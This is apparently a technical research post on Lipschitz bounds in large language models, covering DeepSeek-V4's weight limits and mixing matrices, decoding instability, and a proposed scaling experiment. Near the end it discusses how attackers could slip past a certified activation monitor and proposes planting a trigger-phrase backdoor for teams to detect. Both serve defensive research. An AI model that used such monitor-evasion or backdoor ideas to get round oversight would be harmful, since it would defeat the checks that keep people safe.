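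If the updates have a norm of up to ρ, the limit becomes ρ/λ. DeepSeek uses λ = 0.1 but multiplies each update by 0.18 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, so that learning rates chosen for AdamW still work. Each layer divides the tokens among many small feed-forward networks called experts, whose matrices measure 7,168 by 3,072. Their updates therefore have a norm of about 15, and the limit is about 152 instead of 10. On the RMS scale that Newhouse and colleagues use for their caps, that is about 230 for the matrices leading into an expert and 100 for the one leading out. Both are well above their cap of 16, which already gave a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

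The trained weights are probably well below these limits. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's peak learning rate of 0.0002, a matrix would need about 50,000 updates in the same direction to grow from zero to 63% of the limit.

Muon's updates can also exceed the limit, because Muon uses a fast approximation to make them orthogonal. DeepSeek therefore adds two correction rounds, which would reduce a singular value of 1.1 to 1.009 and then to 1.00004. The limit doesn't apply to the embeddings and the output layer, because AdamW still trains them.

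### Limiting attention scores

Attention scores can grow during training until the run becomes unstable. Moonshot AI dealt with this in Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, by using the MuonClip optimizer, which Newhouse and colleagues describe as constraining the query and key weights directly. If the largest score in an attention head exceeds a threshold, query-key clipping shrinks that head's query and key matrices. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so halving both matrices reduces a score of 400 to 100.

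The clipping reacts to scores that occur in training, so it doesn't limit the scores on other inputs. Small scores don't guarantee low sensitivity either. In the earlier example with tokens at 0, 100 and −100, attention magnified a change by a factor of more than 5,000 with scores between −1 and 1.

DeepSeek-V4 rescales queries and keys to a standard size before computing attention scores, so it doesn't use clipping. The rescaling limits the scores on every input, but like layer normalization, it can greatly magnify differences between vectors close to zero.

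### Mixing matrices that never stretch

DeepSeek-V4 also contains a true norm constraint. Hyper-connections extend residual connections by keeping several parallel copies of the activations, called streams. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output back to all of them. A small matrix B mixes the streams from one layer to the next.

*mHC* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek paper, traces a weakness of this design to the product of the mixing matrices B over many layers. If each B stretched the same direction by 10%, 61 layers would stretch it 335-fold. DeepSeek therefore makes B doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to one. Such a matrix is a weighted average of matrices that only reorder the streams. Reordering preserves length, so neither B nor a product of such matrices can increase it. To compute B, the model makes all entries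 positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

This constraint works in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but it covers only the mixing. Each layer also adds its own output to the streams, and nothing makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. Even if every layer were 1-Lipschitz, reading from the four streams could double a change and writing back could quadruple it. With fixed weights for reading, writing and mixing, the bound would be 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 for one step and about 10⁵⁸ for 61 steps. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, warns that weights above one for writing can repeatedly amplify the layers' outputs, and modifies the design.

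The mixing matrix B also depends on the input. Suppose two streams contain 100 and −100, and a tiny change in the input moves B 1% of the way from leaving the streams alone to swapping them. Each stream then changes by 2, even though B's norm stays at 1.

*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint also limits what the network can express. For example, a matrix without negative entries can't subtract one stream from another.

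### Stable training without a bound

Even with Muon and constrained mixing, DeepSeek's training runs had sudden jumps in the loss. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The developers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies, though they say they don't fully understand why these work. One is to assign tokens to experts using slightly older weights, and the other is to clamp the activations inside each expert.

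As a side effect, clamping gives a finite Lipschitz constant to the step where the experts multiply pairs of numbers computed from the activations. Without clamping, a product xy has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope in x is y, which can be arbitrarily large. When clamping limits both factors to about 10, the constant of this step is about 14.

Other developers have avoided the jumps without clamping. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a 125-billion-parameter model trained with no loss spikes, using neither clamping nor query-key clipping. The Qwen team attributes this partly to Muon and partly to a gate on the residual streams, and its design omits the mixing matrix. However, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes loss spikes and rollbacks in a 375-billion-parameter model. Newhouse and colleagues had hoped that Lipschitz bounds would prevent loss spikes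 in the largest runs. Qwen's result weakens that reason for accepting the drawbacks of a bound.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no finite Lipschitz constant because arbitrarily small changes can make its output jump. Each expert layer uses 6 of its 384 experts for each token, selected by score in most layers. If two experts are almost tied for sixth place, a tiny change in their scores can replace one with the other. Sparse attention, which reads only the highest-scoring parts of the context, has the same problem in DeepSeek's and Qwen's models. Limiting the weights can't remove these jumps. A bounded version would have to use every expert or blend them smoothly, which would lose much of the computation saved by using only a few.

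### The case for feasibility

Hu and colleagues argue that bounded networks can benefit from scaling as other networks do. They attribute the earlier plateau largely to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal, which their optimizer greatly reduces. Pethick and colleagues tested Scion, an optimizer that controls weight norms, on language models with up to three billion parameters. Scion trained them faster than standard methods, and settings chosen on small models also worked on larger ones. So controlling norms needn't slow training, although Pethick and colleagues weren't trying to keep the whole network's bound small.

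Large models may also be much less sensitive than their bounds suggest. Newhouse and colleagues found that their model's activations stayed far below the worst case, and Farid found that different layers in Pythia mostly stretch different directions. If so, a better calculation might prove a much smaller bound for the same weights.

Depth alone doesn't prevent a useful bound either. With Large and colleagues' averaged connections, a stack of blocks that each have a Lipschitz bound of κ has a total bound of at most e^(κ−1). The total stays below 10 if each block's bound is at most 3.3, whether the stack has 24 blocks or 1,000.

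### The case against

That calculation requires activations to stay within norm 1, because attention becomes more sensitive as activations grow. Newhouse and colleagues couldn't get good performance without relaxing this condition, and once they relaxed it, their bound grew rapidly with depth. They conclude that progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global bound. Their model with a bound of 10 was 18 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The faster training they saw in small bounded models disappeared at 145 million parameters.

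LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter classifier, contains no attention, so it doesn't show whether a frontier language model could be trained with a useful bound. They left attention out because its sensitivity is hard to control. A language model needs some way to pick out one relevant token among thousands. Sharp attention can do this, but it uses up much of the Lipschitz bound of 3.3 available to each block.

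DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 11,000 times as many parameters as Newhouse and colleagues' largest model and trained on about 12,000 times as many tokens. Its training took roughly four million times as much computation, counting only the 49 billion parameters it uses for each token. Extrapolating that far from one small model is guesswork. A loose bound on a very large dense model looks achievable with existing tools, but there is no evidence yet that scale alone would make the bound useful.

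### Why generated text can still change

Even a useful bound on the forward pass wouldn't guarantee that generated text stays the same after a small disturbance, because the bound can't rule out near-ties and choosing a token is discontinuous. If the top two scores are 2.000 and 1.999, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.0006 reverses their order. The next input then contains a different token. If the two tokens' embeddings are perpendicular and have norm 1, that input moves by 1.41, however small the original disturbance was.

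With greedy decoding, the text is guaranteed to stay the same only if the disturbance leaves the same token in the lead at every step. Suppose a disturbance can reverse leads below 0.001, and one token in 10,000 has such a small lead. A text of 100 tokens then has a 1% chance of containing at least one such token, and a text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. After the first change, the two runs continue from different texts, so the original guarantee no longer applies. The new text may still be as good, for instance if the model wrote "large" instead of "big".

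When a model samples tokens at random, a bound limits how much a small change to the prompt's embeddings can change the probability of an output. Suppose the change moves every score by at most ε at each step. At temperature T, the probability of each token then changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε/T), and the probability of any text of n tokens by a factor of at most e^(2nε/T). With ε = 0.001 and T = 1, the limit for a whole text is a factor of 1.22 for 100 tokens and 485 million for 10,000. A bound could therefore help someone estimate how likely a model is to give a certain short answer, but not a long one.

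In the variant that Farid describes, the model feeds back an average embedding instead of a chosen token, which removes the discontinuity. The per-step bounds would then multiply to give a bound over many steps. But even a bound of 1.01 per step would let a disturbance grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

### Bounding only part of the system

A bound that holds only near a real input can be far smaller than a global one. In the example with tokens at 0, 100 and −100, attention's output changes extremely fast when the first token is near 0. But when that token is anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, it puts nearly all its attention weight on the token at 100, and the output barely changes, so a local bound over that range would be almost zero.

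A local bound would let researchers prove that an answer, or a simplified explanation of it, holds throughout a small region. Researchers can compute exact local constants for small networks, and Huang and colleagues used local bounds in 2021 to train certifiably robust classifiers. In a language model, the region would usually contain no other text, because replacing a token moves its embedding by about 1.41. The proof could therefore cover noise or rounding errors, but not rewording. Multiplying the layers' bounds would still give too loose a result. Even with all activations within norm 1, the rough calculation for Newhouse and colleagues' largest model gave a bound of 10⁵³.

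Developers could instead bound only the last few layers. If the last four blocks each had a bound of 1.5, together they could magnify an error by at most about 5. A researcher who could predict the activations entering those blocks to within 0.01 could then predict their output to within about 0.05. The earlier layers could keep their experts and sparse attention, but the bound wouldn't help explain how they work. Bounding a layer in the middle is less helpful because later layers can magnify any error in its output. Kim and colleagues' deeper models lost little performance when every attention layer was 1-Lipschitz, so partial constraints may not reduce performance much. But that experiment didn't test interpretability.

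A third option is to leave the large model unchanged and train a small bounded model to monitor it. The monitor could read the large model's activations and flag, for example, conversations about making weapons. The simplest monitor computes w·a + b from the activations a, where w has length one. It is already 1-Lipschitz, and the absolute value of its score is the exact distance from a to the decision boundary. A bounded network could learn a curved boundary and still provide a certified radius, but it would be worth using only if it were more accurate than the linear monitor.

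The monitor's certificate would describe the monitor's decisions and wouldn't explain the large model. It could also give little protection against attackers, because they change the text and not the activations. If the monitor certifies a radius of 0.5 around some activations, and the large model can stretch changes in its embeddings 1,000-fold, as the trained Pythia models did, then the certificate covers embedding changes of only 0.0005. A monitor that reads the text directly, such as the simple classifier with an edit-distance bound, avoids this problem. LipNeXt is the nearest evidence that such monitors could be large and reasonably accurate, but it classifies images. A certified monitor is still probably the most practical of the partial designs, because it has to be good at only one task.

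### A scaling experiment

The most important unknown is whether the cost of a bound grows or shrinks with scale. To find out, researchers could train matched models with 150 million, 500 million, 1.5 billion and 5 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of the largest runs would take about 1/3,000 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining computation. All the models should be dense and use full attention, so that none of them makes abrupt choices between experts or parts of the context. At each size, the comparison needs several versions:

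| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Baseline |
| Averaged connections and 1/d attention, with normalization and no weight caps | Cost of the changed architecture |
| Same architecture without normalization, with weight caps of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 | Cost of progressively looser bounds |
| Ordinary transformer with a penalty on measured sensitivity | Effect of lower sensitivity without a proof |

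Every version should get the same data in the same order, the same amount of hyperparameter tuning, and at least three random initializations. The caps cover the range between 1 and 8, which is missing from Newhouse and colleagues' results.

The main measure of the bound's overhead would be how much more computation a bounded model needs to reach the ordinary model's loss. If the factor is 4 at every model size, developers can decide whether the bound is worth the extra computation, but if it doubles from each size to the next, a bounded frontier model is unrealistic.

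To compare sensitivity, researchers would measure how much each model amplifies small input changes on the same unseen texts, then search for inputs where the amplification is greater. They should compare the results with the top token's lead over the runner-up, because rescaling the scores changes both, and report the proven bound separately. They also need to decide in advance what bound would be useful. One reasonable standard is that a token leading by 5 must stay on top when every embedding changes by 0.14, a tenth of the distance between unrelated tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the RMS measure used earlier, that requires a bound of about 0.11. A bound calculated directly for the difference between two scores might meet the standard more easily.

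Researchers should preregister the interpretability tests by publishing the tasks, scoring rules and predictions before they see any results. The tests should compare models with equal loss, since a less capable model may be easier to explain only because it does less. One task could be to find the smallest circuit for each of a set of simple behaviours, with a weight-sparse model for comparison. Another could be to replace a component with a short rule and predict the model's output on new texts. The experimenters could also plant a mechanism during training, such as one that changes the model's answers when a certain phrase appears, and ask a separate team to find it. This task has a known right answer, unlike finding circuits in an ordinary model.

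A useful bound should help most with the replacement task, because it limits the error an imperfect rule can cause. If circuits and planted mechanisms are no easier to find in the bounded models, the bound helps people check explanations but not discover them. If models trained with only a sensitivity penalty do equally well on every task, developers could get the same benefit without proving a bound.
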